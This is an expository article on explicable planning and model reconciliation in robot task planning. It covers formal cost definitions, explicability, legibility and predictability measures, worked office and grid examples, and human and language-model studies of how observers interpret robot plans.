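# Explicable planning and model reconciliation explanations

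## Why a robot's best plan can look wrong to the person watching

Explicable planning and model reconciliation are two methods for keeping the behaviour of a robot, or any other planning program, understandable to the people watching it. Both come from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A robot chooses its actions using its own description of the task, but a person judges those actions by their beliefs about the robot, which may be outdated or wrong. In explicable planning, the robot picks a plan close to what the person expects, even if another plan is better by its own description of the task. In model reconciliation, the robot keeps its plan and corrects the beliefs that make the plan look odd.

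### Planning problems and optimal plans

Most of the work uses classical planning, where the planner knows the starting situation completely and every action has one certain outcome. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book-length account of the research, build a planning model M from these parts:

- A set of facts F, such as "the corridor is clear". A state of the world is the set of facts that hold in it, and any fact missing from the set counts as false.
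- A set of actions A. Each action a has preconditions, pre(a), which must hold before the robot can take it. It also has effects: the facts it makes true, adds(a), and the facts it makes false, dels(a).
- A starting state I.
- A goal G, which lists only the facts that matter and leaves the rest open.
- A cost C(a), greater than zero, for every action.

The robot can take action a in state s if all of the action's preconditions hold in s, written pre(a) ⊆ s. The action removes the facts it makes false and then adds the facts it makes true, so the new state is (s \ dels(a)) ∪ adds(a). A plan π is a sequence of actions. It is valid if the robot can take each action in turn and the final state satisfies the goal. The plan's cost C(π, M) is the sum of its actions' costs, or infinity if the plan fails in M. An optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest cost, written C*_M.

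Researchers usually write such models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and his colleagues developed in 1998 for an international planning competition. PDDL splits a model into a domain, which describes what all problems of a type share, and a problem, which gives one starting state and goal.

A delivery robot in the mail room of an office building has a parcel for an office at the far end. Driving down the corridor costs 2 and requires the corridor to be clear. Going through the lobby takes two moves that cost 3 each, and the second requires the lobby door to be unlocked. The robot can also push obstacles out of the corridor at a cost of 7. This morning somebody left a stack of boxes in the corridor, so the fact "corridor clear" is missing from the robot's starting state, and the plan to drive straight down it fails at the first action. The cheapest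 valid plan is the lobby detour, which costs 6. Clearing the boxes and then using the corridor would cost 9.

### Three models

Suppose a colleague who has not seen the boxes watches the robot turn towards the lobby. Distinguishing three models helps describe what goes wrong.

The robot model, M^R, is the one just described: the actions, costs, starting state and goal with which the robot plans.

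The robot also needs a model of the human, M_r^H, which is its estimate of what the person wants and can do. The robot can use this model to help the person, or at least keep out of the way. For example, the robot might hold the lobby door for someone whose hands are full.

The mental model, M_h^R, is what the human believes the robot model to be. The robot cannot observe this belief directly, so it must work with an estimate, and most papers use the same symbol for both. (Some write M^H instead, which can be mistaken for a model of the human's own abilities.) Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the mental model captures what the human expects of the robot, so the robot may be unable to carry out plans made with it. The robot must therefore also use M^R when it plans.

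In the office, the two models of the robot differ only in that the colleague's includes "corridor clear" in the starting state. The costs are as follows.

| Plan | Cost in the robot model M^R | Cost in the mental model M_h^R |
|---|---|---|
| Straight down the corridor | infinite (the plan fails) | 2 |
| Round by the lobby | 6 | 6 |
| Clear the boxes, then the corridor | 9 | 9 |

The detour is the best the robot can do, and to the colleague it looks three times as expensive as it needs to be. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, state the mismatch in general form. A plan π calls for explanation when

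C(π, M^R) = C* in the robot model, but C(π, M_h^R) > C* in the mental model,

where each C* is the cost of the best plan in the model concerned. The second half also covers plans that look impossible. If the colleague believes in addition that the lobby door is locked, the detour fails in the mental model and its cost there is infinite.

A blocked corridor is a difference in the starting state. The person may also be wrong about the robot's goal, or about what its actions require and bring about. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) sort the differences for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm by whether they concern objects or actions, and whether they concern general knowledge or the current scene. A user may assume that the robot recognises thermos bottles when its database has no such object, or that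 it has detected the bottle on the table when its camera has missed it. The user may also think that the robot can pour from bottles when nobody has programmed it to, or that it can pour right now when it must pick up the bottle first. According to *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), large differences are more common when the robot's physical abilities are very unlike the person's and when the person is not an expert.

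### What the robot can do about it

One option is for the robot to conform to what the observer expects. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, gives a search-and-rescue version of the corridor example, in which debris blocks the shortest path and a commander outside the building still has the old map. The robot can remove the debris and take the path the commander expects. In the office, conforming means clearing the boxes, which raises the plan's cost from 6 to 9. If the boxes were too heavy for the robot to move, no plan through the corridor would exist and it could not conform.

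Whether clearing the boxes counts as conforming depends on how one measures closeness to the expected plan. Kambhampati treats it as the explicable choice, and it does put the robot on the expected route. But the detour is closer if only cost matters, at least with the numbers used here. In the mental model, the expected plan costs 2, the detour 6, and the clearing plan 9. A colleague who sees a robot move boxes aside would probably notice them and change their mind about the corridor, but comparing costs in a fixed mental model doesn't account for that.

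The robot can instead take the lobby route and explain to the colleague that boxes are blocking the corridor. This message is a model update E with one correction, which removes "corridor clear" from the starting state. In the corrected model M_h^R + E, the corridor plan fails and the detour is optimal with a cost of 6, as it is in the robot's own model. The colleague who also thinks that the lobby door is locked needs two corrections. If told only about the boxes, they would expect the robot to clear them, since the detour would still look impossible. If told only about the door, they would still expect the robot to take the corridor. The robot could avoid working out which corrections are needed by sending its whole model, but Kambhampati notes that in most realistic tasks this would require a lot of communication and be hard for the person to take in. Much of the research on explanation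 therefore concerns which few corrections are enough.

A robot can also combine the two approaches, partly following the plan the person expects and partly explaining its own. The expected plan may be impractical for the robot because the person does not know about some safety constraint, while a full explanation may be too long to send over a poor radio link. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, describe a robot that has just received a software update with complex new manoeuvres. Using all of them at once might frighten the people around it. The robot could explain and use a few, and keep its older, less efficient behaviour for everything else until people have learned about the rest.

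The last option is to change the surroundings so that the expected plan becomes the best one. For example, if somebody puts up a shelf in the mail room, the boxes can go there and the corridor stays clear. A shelf would not be worth the effort for one parcel. Sreedharan and colleagues recommend redesign where the expected plan is infeasible or would take far too much time or effort, and especially where the robot repeats the same tasks in the same place.

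### Where the idea came from

This research began in Subbarao Kambhampati's Yochan Lab at Arizona State University. Sreedharan and colleagues trace the group's interest in human-machine teams to an earlier project for the US Office of Naval Research with Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University. Existing planners already took people into account, but they modelled what the person was about to do and how the robot could help or avoid a collision. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, also modelled how the human sees the robot. Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017), in *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, later described this as the last step in a progression from robots that only react, to robots that model the world, to robots that model other agents, and finally to robots that model how other agents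 model them.

Zhang and colleagues introduce the problem with a robot that has to darken a room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and breaking the bulbs may be the lowest-cost plan if the robot has trouble moving about. The example mixes two difficulties: the person does not know about the robot's trouble, and the robot's costs leave out something the person cares about. Learning of the trouble would help the person understand the choice, but they would still want the bulbs whole. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, a survey of their group's own work, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati list differences in the cost function among the issues they had not yet addressed.

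The work on explanation responded to an older practice in which planners justified their decisions by their own state, actions and goals. Chakraborti and colleagues called the result a soliloquy. Such an explanation may help an expert who is debugging the system and knows its model well. In the office, though, the robot would in effect be saying "the lobby route is the best", which the colleague has good reason to think is false. Other researchers at the time put more weight on what planner and user have in common. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) saw the explicit models that planners use as a familiar basis for communicating with users, though they acknowledged a gap between planning algorithms and the way people solve problems.

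### What most of the work assumes

Much of the research assumes that the person knows the robot's goal. In the setting of Zhang and colleagues, the person knows the goal because they gave it to the robot. The formal definition of an explanation is broader, since a model update can also correct the person's mistaken belief about the goal. When an observer is unsure of the goal from the start, there is a separate question of legibility, which is how well the robot's behaviour reveals the goal.

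A stronger assumption is that the robot already has the person's mental model, written in the same language as its own. Chakraborti and colleagues say they assume this to focus on computing explanations, and that in practice the robot would have to learn the model. The assumption is a fair approximation in households and factories, where settled ways of doing things let a designer write down what people will expect. It can also be fair for a rescue team, which may start with one shared map that goes out of date only as the robot explores. For robots that assist people with disabilities, Besch and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic, because people can't be asked to spell out everything they believe about a robot. Their system uses a language model to guess the relevant difference between the two models from the user's question.

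The mismatch condition also assumes that the human reasons as well as a planner. It says a plan looks wrong when it has a higher cost than the best plan in the mental model, but a person can only see this if they can work out the best plan. Most people can do that for three routes through an office, but not for a plan of eighty actions. They might accept a wasteful plan, or be puzzled by an optimal one even after every false belief is corrected. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that most work on interpretable behaviour treats people as perfectly rational, and they leave better models of limited reasoning to future work. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans at all. In hybrid systems, which combine separate events with continuous change such as a draining battery, optimal planning is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve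 every case.

Two simplifications are easier to overlook. First, in most of these problems, the person only watches. Chakraborti and colleagues leave the human's own actions out of the formal problem, arguing that earlier work had already covered how to plan around them. Second, the robot is usually right in the examples, as when the boxes really are in the corridor. A robot with a faulty sensor would send the same message about an empty corridor, because it can explain only what its own model contains.

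## Explicability, legibility and predictability compared

Someone watching a delivery robot may wonder whether it is behaving as it should (explicability), which office it is heading for (legibility), or which way it will turn next (predictability). Planning researchers treat these as separate properties, but different groups used the terms with overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues therefore proposed a common framework in *Explicability?* (2018) and presented it at a planning conference in 2019.

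### A common framework

In this framework, an agent has its own planning problem, and an observer has either one model of that problem or several candidate models, which may differ only in the goal. While the agent acts, the observer sees a prefix π̄, the actions taken so far, and considers its completions, the ways of continuing that would reach the goal in the observer's model. Which completions count depends on how the observer reasons, since an observer may accept any plan that reaches the goal or only an optimal one.

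| Property | The observer's question | What the observer believes | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicability | Is this a plan I expected? | One model, possibly wrong | The plan as a whole |
| Legibility | Which goal or model is behind this? | Several candidate models | What the robot has done so far |
| Predictability | What will it do next? | One model, usually taken to be correct | What the robot has yet to do |

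In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues score explicability by distance:

E(π) = −min D(π, π′), over all plans π′ that the observer expects.

If the observer expects optimal plans and D is the cost difference in the mental model, the score becomes C* − C(π, M_h^R). A plan that looks optimal to the observer scores zero. The lobby detour in the earlier office example scores 2 − 6 = −4.

Legibility is the probability that the observer gives to the robot's true goal after seeing the prefix:

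L(π̄) = P(true goal | π̄).

By Bayes' rule, a goal becomes more probable when the actions so far would be a sensible way to pursue it. The same formula works for any other part of the model that the observer is unsure about.

For predictability, the observer knows the goal and has to guess the remaining actions. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, define the t-predictability of a plan with actions a₁ to a_T as

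P(a_{t+1}, …, a_T | starting state, goal, a₁, …, a_t),

where t is the number of actions the observer has seen. A simpler score, which the book uses, is one divided by the number of possible completions.

The probabilities depend on how likely the observer thinks the robot is to choose each plan. Researchers commonly assume that the observer expects the robot to be roughly rational, with P(π) proportional to e^(−βC(π)). If β is very large, the observer expects only the plans with the lowest C(π), and if β is zero, they consider every plan equally likely.

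### Why the observers differ

Explicability is a problem only if the observer's model may be wrong. An observer who had the robot's own model and could plan equally well would expect its optimal plans, so the robot could just carry one out. Legibility needs an observer with several hypotheses, because someone who considers only one goal is certain of it before the robot moves. According to *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), the usual definition of legibility also assumes that one of these hypotheses is true.

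A robot can be hard to predict even when it and the observer agree about everything, because several plans may be equally good. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that people will need explicable behaviour less as they get used to a robot's quirks. They do not expect the need for legibility and predictability to decline in the same way, because people who work alongside a robot still have to coordinate with it.

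### Two goals and a cable on the floor

The grid below shows an open office floor. The robot starts at S and has a parcel for office A, but the observer thinks it could be going to A or B. The robot can move left, right or up, and each move costs 1. A cable runs between rows 1 and 2 but stops short of column 1. Crossing the cable costs an extra 3. The observer's map doesn't show the cable.

```
row 4   .  A  .  .  .  B  .
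row 3   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 2   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
           ================
row 1   .  .  .  S  .  .  .
column  1  2  3  4  5  6  7
```

On the observer's map, the ten shortest routes to A each take five moves, two left and three up in some order. Each route actually costs 8 because it crosses the cable. The robot's best option is to go round the end of the cable, which takes seven moves and costs 7.

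| Plan | Cost in M^R | Cost in M_h^R | First move that favours A over B | Shortest ways on to A after two moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, up, up, left, left | 8 | 5 | Fourth | 3 |
| Left, left, left, up, up, up, right | 7 | 7 | First | 1 |
| Left, up, up, up, left | 8 | 5 | First | 3 |
| Left, left, up, up, up | 8 | 5 | First | 1 |

The first plan is explicable but not legible. It is a shortest route on the observer's map, but its first three moves are just as good a start towards B, so the probability of A stays at one half until the robot turns left.

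The route round the cable is legible but not explicable. Moving left at the start fits a shortest route to A but would add two moves to a trip to B. If the observer starts with equal probabilities, takes β = 1 and weighs each goal by how many moves the path so far adds to a trip there, the probability of A after this move is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88. It rises to 0.98 after the second move. The third move takes the robot past A's column, which makes the trip two moves longer for either goal, so the probabilities don't change. The observer still thinks the robot is going to A, but can't see why it is taking seven moves to make a five-move trip.

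The third plan is explicable but hard to predict. Even an observer who knows the goal cannot tell in which row the robot will make its second left turn. Four shortest continuations are possible after the first move, three after the second, two after the third, and one after the fourth.

The last plan does well on all three properties, and it costs the robot only 1 more than its best route.

The grid also shows a weakness in counting completions. After two moves along the route round the cable, only one shortest way to A remains on the observer's map, so the plan gets the highest possible score, even though that way is straight up and the robot goes left. The probability used by Fisac and colleagues avoids this problem because it measures how likely the observer is to guess the robot's actual remaining moves. Chakraborti and colleagues avoid it by requiring a predictable plan to also be explicable.

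### Odd first moves

Before the robot moves, a plan is predictable only if the observer would expect it. Once the observer has seen a few actions, even an unexpected plan can be predictable, because a strange opening can make the rest obvious. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a robot that must visit five targets in any order. The shortest route starts at target 5, after which the order of targets 1, 2 and 3 is unclear. If the robot starts at target 1 instead, people can easily guess that it will continue with 2, 3, 4 and 5. This route is longer, but a partner can plan around it sooner.

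They tested this online with 200 participants, after excluding 42 others. Each participant saw a robot visit zero, one or two targets and then guessed the order of the rest. People guessed significantly better when the robot had planned for predictability, and their success rates correlated at 0.87 with the model's predictions. In a second study with physical robots, people did the task more effectively with the predictable robot and preferred it to one that took the shortest route.

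Research on robot arms had already found that showing the goal can conflict with moving as expected, and the experiments in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) confirmed it. Researchers in motion planning can often assume that people expect short, direct paths, so they do not need a separate mental model. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) addressed the conflict by limiting how far a movement could be exaggerated. People read the robot's intent significantly better within that limit, but motion beyond it confused them and made them less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

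### When the observer starts to doubt

The usual definition of legibility cannot explain this confusion, because it assumes that the observer never doubts the list of candidate goals. The observer still judges the true goal most likely when the route is strange, as long as the route would be even stranger for the other goals. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore add a hypothesis, M⁰, that the robot's model is none of those the observer is considering. Every behaviour has the same small probability under M⁰, so M⁰ becomes more probable when the robot does something that is very unlikely under all the other models.

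Explicability is then the total probability of all models other than M⁰, and legibility is the part of that total that comes from models with the true goal. Legibility therefore cannot exceed explicability, and a thoroughly inexplicable plan is also illegible. The route around the cable is legible only to an observer who is sure that A and B are the only options. Any other observer might see the robot drive past A's column and suspect a third destination.

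In one of their experiments, participants saw part of a robot's route and guessed its goal. The researchers told them the goal might be coffee, mail or something else. One group saw a roundabout route after which the robot could no longer reach the mail, so under the older definition the route would be clear evidence for coffee. Of 30 people, 27 answered that the goal was neither coffee nor mail. In the other group, which saw an explicable route, 28 of 31 correctly answered coffee. The result supports the argument, but the scene also contained a plant and a bin that the researchers hadn't mentioned. Some participants may have concluded that the robot was going to the bin, and no group saw the roundabout route without these objects.

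Another experiment tested whether distance from the expected plan is enough to measure explicability. The Bayesian version implies that a plan is more surprising if the robot had many better ones available. The researchers showed people the same detour on two nearly identical maps, one of which offered more routes to the goal. On a scale from 0 to 10, the 22 people whose answers they kept rated their surprise at 8.2 on the map with more routes and 7.6 on the other (p = 0.04). The difference and the sample are both small, but the difference is in the predicted direction.

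The revised version, *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021), derives the older definitions as special cases. The usual definition of explicability follows if the observer has one ordinary model plus M⁰ and judges only the finished plan. The usual definition of legibility follows if the observer gives M⁰ zero probability.

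In the 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues also raise an ethical objection to explicable behaviour. If the robot crosses the cable to look normal, the observer still believes the floor is clear. They compare this to a white lie. The robot could instead choose the least surprising of the plans that are optimal in its own model, which they consider a lie by omission. In the grid this would not help much, since every optimal plan goes round the cable.

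### Other uses of the same words

In the 2015 paper by Zhang and colleagues, explicability and predictability both depend on the labels people give to a robot's actions. An action is explicable if people can associate it with a task, such as collecting a box, and a plan is predictable if they can tell which task comes next. Zhang and colleagues note that legibility in motion planning is analogous to this predictability.

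Chakraborti and colleagues see it as closer to predictability in their own sense, because it concerns the rest of the plan. Both comparisons have some basis, since people in Zhang's setting know the overall goal and look ahead, as in predictability, but they infer the purpose of the next few actions, which is more like legibility. Chakraborti and colleagues are more critical of the label-based version of explicability. Somebody may recognise what each action is for without having expected the plan.

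"Plan legibility" is also ambiguous. In the book by Sreedharan and colleagues, it means how well an observer can tell which plan the robot is following when they know its goal but can't see all of its actions. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2021) uses it for how well a plan reveals its goal. "Transparent planning" means the same as goal legibility.

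### Legibility with a mistaken observer

Persiani and Hellström distinguish legibility from explicability and model reconciliation, but they do not assume that the observer has the robot's model. The robot estimates the observer's mental model of the task and calculates legibility in that model. In their rescue example, a commander has a map without obstacles and thinks the robot could be heading for any room. The robot chooses a route that stays away from the other rooms, even though this means crossing some obstacles the commander doesn't know about. A false belief about the map can thus affect legibility as well as explicability. To exclude cases that call for an explanation, they assume that every plan in the robot's model has exactly one valid counterpart in the observer's.

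For each candidate goal, their method divides the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan that includes the actions seen so far. A higher ratio makes the goal more probable. After one move left in the cable grid, the ratio is 5/5 for A and 5/7 for B. An existing planner then generates up to 200 different plans for the true goal, and the method picks the one with the highest average legibility over its steps after subtracting a penalty γ for length.

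They tested this on nine standard planning domains with four candidate goals per problem. Without a length penalty, and with an observer who saw every action, the results varied widely:

| Domain | Legibility compared with the optimal plan | Length compared with the optimal plan |
|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32 times | 1.10 times |
| Logistics | 3.08 times | 3.21 times |
| Blocks-world | 2.44 times | 6.24 times |
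| Intrusion detection | 1.00 times | 1.00 times |

Persiani and Hellström attribute the very long plans to loops of actions that keep raising the score. With γ = 0.1, the blocks-world plans returned to optimal length, but the gain in legibility also disappeared.

A person who saw a robot repeat itself like this might well think it was broken. The method cannot take this into account because it has no equivalent of M⁰. Its benchmark used simulated observers, who missed up to 80 per cent of the actions and their details but had no false beliefs about the task. Persiani and Hellström leave it to future work to test whether people's judgements of the plans would match their model.

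## A rover whose plans people labelled: learning an explicability score

A robot can learn how odd its plans look by asking people to judge some of them. Zhang and colleagues took this approach in the 2015 paper that introduced explicable planning. Their robot looks for the plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α · dist(π, π_H),

where π_H is the plan the person expects, dist measures how different the two plans are, and α sets how much extra cost the robot should accept for a closer match. If α is zero, the robot simply takes its cheapest plan.

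The robot can calculate the cost from its own model, but the expected plan comes from the hidden mental model, which may not even use the same terms. A person might think of "picking up the cup" where the robot's model has a series of arm movements. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave the mental model alone and learn the distance from people's judgements. They assume that people make sense of a plan by linking each action to a task, so that

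dist(π, π_H) = F(L*(π)),

where L* gives the tags a person would attach to the actions, and F turns the tags into a number.

### Tagging the rover's actions

The example is a rover on a grid of nine locations, numbered 0 to 8. It must put a resource into the storage area at location 3 and observe two marked locations, one of which is location 0. The rover starts at location 5, and a resource is at location 4, on the way to the storage area. An observer who knows the goal watches one action at a time, labels each action with the task it seems to serve (collect, store, observe, or none), and notes which task they expect next.

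| Action | Task it seems to serve | Task expected next | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from 5 to 4 | Collect | Store | 1/1 = 1 |
| Load the resource at 4 | Collect | Store | 2/2 = 1 |
| Drive from 4 to 1 | Observe | Store | 3/3 = 1 |
| Drive back from 1 to 4 | None | None | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The explicability score is the share of actions that have a tag. The fourth action gets no tag because the rover turns back without observing anything. If the rover finishes the job with four more actions that people can tag, the whole plan scores 7/8, or about 0.88.

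The third action surprises the observer, who expected the rover to go straight to the storage area. But location 1 is next to location 0, so the observer can still see a purpose in the move, and it counts fully toward the explicability score. The surprise lowers only the plan's predictability in Zhang's sense. Chakraborti and colleagues saw this weakness in label-based explicability.

Suppose the distance is one minus the score, and the rover can choose between a plan with cost 20 and score 0.70 and a plan with cost 22 and score 0.95. The objective is 20 + 0.30α for the first plan and 22 + 0.05α for the second, so the rover should choose the second if α is above 8.

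### Teaching a planner to predict the tags

People cannot tag every plan the robot considers, so Zhang and colleagues trained a conditional random field to do it. This is a statistical model for labelling sequences. Given the observations x for a whole plan, a simple version assigns each possible sequence of tags y the probability

P(y | x) = (1/Z(x)) · ∏ Φ(y_{i−1}, y_i, x),

with one factor Φ for each step i. A factor is large if a tag suits both the observations and the tag before it, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training adjusts the factors so that the tags people actually gave become probable. Since each factor covers two neighbouring tags, the model can learn that "store" often follows "collect".

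The observations include a description of each action and the facts that hold after it, such as where the rover and resources are. They can also include how the robot moves, because a person may see a river crossing as swimming or pedalling depending on the motion. Details of the interaction, such as how close the robot is to the person, can help too.

The simplest way to use the trained model is to generate several plans within a cost limit, tag them and pick the one with the best score. Zhang and colleagues also built the score into FastForward (FF), a planner that estimates the distance to the goal by solving an easier problem in which actions never make facts false. Their version, FF-EXPD, adds the solution of the easier problem to the actions chosen so far, tags the result, and combines its score with the estimated cost. The score of this combined sequence only roughly predicts the final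 plan's score, because the added actions may not form a valid plan.

### Testing the labels

For a large test in simulation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the human judges with a rule. The rover had hidden locations to visit in addition to its public goal, so it often seemed to wander. The rule left an action untagged if it brought the rover no closer to finishing the public goal, or if its task could not be determined. After training on 1,000 plans, the model generally predicted scores between 50 and 150 per cent of the true ones, so a plan with a true score of 0.6 could get anything from 0.3 to 0.9.

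The predictions were still useful for comparing plans. The model's pick from 20 candidates was significantly more explicable than a random pick, except when the rover had at most one hidden location. FF-EXPD also produced more explicable plans than ordinary FF in all six trials of 100 problems each, though the comparison excluded problems where FF's plan already had a predicted score of 0.85 or more. When FF-EXPD planned for predictability, its plans averaged 24.6 steps, compared with 23.1 for FF.

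In the test with people, a robot arm built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones. If a heavy block stood at one side, the least-effort plan could be to leave it there and carry the light blocks to it, even if this took more moves. The researchers tagged plans for 23 training problems themselves. They then picked eight test problems in which the least-effort plan was likely to look odd, and asked 13 people to tag videos of both plans for each.

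| | Cheapest plan | FF-EXPD plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average explicability score | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Average rating out of 10 | 6.92 | 9.65 |

Both differences were significant (p < 0.001). People's overall ratings were also consistent with the scores calculated from their tags, which suggests that counting tagged actions measures something people care about. But the only tag in this study was "building tower", so participants were only deciding whether each action made sense. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether people understand plans by dividing them into tasks.

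### Measuring the distance directly

If a designer can write down the mental model, the robot can compare plans directly. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, assume that people expect the optimal plans of the mental model. They find the expected plan closest to the robot's and measure the difference in three ways:

- Action distance compares the sets of actions in the two plans. It is one minus the number of actions they share, divided by the number that appear in either.
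- Causal-link distance applies the same formula to causal links. A causal link is a pair of consecutive actions in which one makes a fact true and the next needs it.
- State distance compares the facts that hold after each step and averages the differences. If one plan is longer, each extra step counts as completely different.

An autonomous car changing lanes shows why one measure is not enough. The car moves over in three small steps and then switches on its indicator, whereas people expect the indicator first. Both plans contain the same actions, so the action distance is zero. But if a state consists only of the car's position and whether the indicator is on, the plans' states share nothing after each of the first three steps and are identical after the fourth, so the state distance is 3/4.

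To learn how much each distance matters to people, Kulkarni and colleagues asked them to mark every action in a set of plans as explicable or not. They then fit a regression that predicts the share of explicable actions from the three distances. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, gave the best fit, with an R² of 0.90 for the car and 0.75 for a delivery robot. Ridge regression, a linear method, reached only 0.54 and 0.31, so the score is not just a weighted sum of the distances. Kulkarni and colleagues do not mention checking these figures on separate plans, and a random forest can fit its own training data very well.

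The closest expected plan is also only a stand-in for the plan a person has in mind when they judge the robot. Sreedharan and colleagues point out in their book that nobody knows which plan that is.

### Why the search cannot stop at the first plan

Most planners rely on a plan's cost never falling as actions are added, so they can abandon a partial plan once its cost is too high. But an explicability score can rise or fall as the plan grows. If a car turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator, its score falls from 1 after the first two actions to 2/3 after the third. The rover's score in the example above rose from 0.75 after four actions to 0.88 after eight.

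A planner that always extends the partial plan with the best score may therefore finish a mediocre plan while a better one sits unexplored because it started badly. Kulkarni and colleagues deal with this by letting the search continue after it finds a plan. Their "reconciliation search" extends the most promising partial plan, discards anything above a fixed cost bound, and saves each complete plan it finds. It stops when it has covered all plans without loops within the bound. (The name has nothing to do with model reconciliation, since the robot doesn't explain anything.)

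The cost bound plays the same role as α in the earlier objective, but it may be easier for a designer to choose. It is simpler to decide that a delivery may take up to 20 per cent longer than to decide how much weight to give to looking normal. However, the number of plans within the bound can grow exponentially with their length, so a robot that has to stop searching early may not find the most explicable one.

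### Cars and coffee cups

For the car, 20 licensed drivers judged 40 simulated plans and answered eight questions about how an autonomous car should behave. The designer used the majority's answers to write the mental model. For example, all 20 wanted the car to signal before changing lanes. Ten people then judged plans for 13 new problems, and the plans from reconciliation search scored higher than the optimal plans on every problem. In six cases the reconciliation search plans were also optimal, so the car could have behaved as expected without a less efficient plan if its planner had had a way to choose among the optimal ones.

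The delivery robot carried drinks and electronic devices on a tray. The most efficient plan was to take both together, but the explicable plan used separate trips in case the drink spilled. Nine people looked at pictures of the plans for eight problems and gave the separate trips higher scores.

This second result is harder to interpret. The designer gave risky actions a higher cost in the mental model because they could damage something, and the robot's own model didn't include that extra cost. But drinks can spill on electronics, so people may have preferred separate trips because they were the better plan. In that case, the robot's cost function needed correcting.

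### Plans for a person and a robot together

In both studies the person only watches. *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak and Zhang, 2019) extends the label-based score to joint plans, which contain actions for both the human and the robot. The robot makes a joint plan from its own model and an estimate of the human's model. The human also has a joint plan in mind, based on their own abilities and their beliefs about the robot. The robot's estimate and the human's beliefs may both be wrong, so the robot replans whenever the human does something it didn't predict.

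Their planner adds the following estimate to the cost so far:

h = (1 − F) · |whole plan| · |remainder| + |remainder|,

where F is the explicability score of the whole plan and |·| counts actions. Since (1 − F) · |whole plan| is just the number of untagged actions, this simplifies to

h = |remainder| · (1 + number of untagged actions).

If four actions remain and people can make sense of everything, h is 4. Two puzzling actions raise it to 12. The same two actions raise h much less when little of the plan remains.

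Zakershahrak and Zhang tested this in a simulated disaster. A person with an old floor plan told a robot which room to search next, while the robot could detect new obstacles. After each robot action, the system asked the person whether it made sense, which produced 34 training records. On four test problems, 82 per cent of the actions in the new planner's joint plans were explicable, compared with 67 per cent for ordinary FF and 81 per cent for plans made with people. The new planner beat FF on two problems and tied on the other two. All human actions counted as explicable, which probably raised the scores. They did not test whether teams worked better with these plans.

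### Asking a language model instead

Collecting labels for every new task is slow, so it would help if a language model could predict how a person would see a robot's plan. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this with the late-2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The researchers wrote 20 situations about explicability, legibility, predictability and obfuscation (hiding one's goal). The model had to judge whether a human observer would see the relevant property in the robot's behaviour, and 100 people answered the same questions.

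GPT-4's answers did not differ significantly from people's, but a test with samples of 20 could have detected only a large difference. At least one question was also easier than the problem a real robot would face, because it gave the exact route the observer expected and GPT-4 only had to tell that the robot took a different one.

Small changes then caused many errors. In one version, the robot wore a label reading "Not a Legible Agent". The observer could not read the label, so it should have made no difference, but GPT-4's accuracy fell for all four properties. In another version, the observer could not see the robot at all, so the right answer was "can't say". GPT-4 got one of the 20 situations right. GPT-4 also switched between yes and no when asked the same question ten times, but that is weaker evidence because the researchers had set its randomness to the maximum.

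The changes affected people much less. When Verma and colleagues blurred a video of a real robot, 75 per cent of their 20 participants chose "can't say". A version of GPT-4 that could process images reported that it couldn't see the robot, but still answered the question about the robot's behaviour incorrectly.

Newer models that reason step by step before answering cope better with altered stories about people's beliefs, according to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026). The study tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini on new versions of classic false-belief tests, in which a character acts on outdated information. The models answered most correctly but almost always failed on two types of change. In an example of one type, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and Lin moves it while he is away. Adu can presumably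 see the flower when he comes back, but Claude answered that he would look on the chest, as in the classic test where the object is hidden. A robot relying on such an answer might wrongly conclude that a colleague standing next to the boxes in a corridor still expects it to drive through.

In robotics, how often models agree with people depends on what the models have to judge. *R^3* (2026) used models to score 100 answers about what a robot was seeing. The models agreed with the majority of human raters 90 to 93 times, almost as often as individual raters did. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with people on whether a robot had completed its task in 78 of 100 video clips. A judge can check the answers to both kinds of question against the scene.

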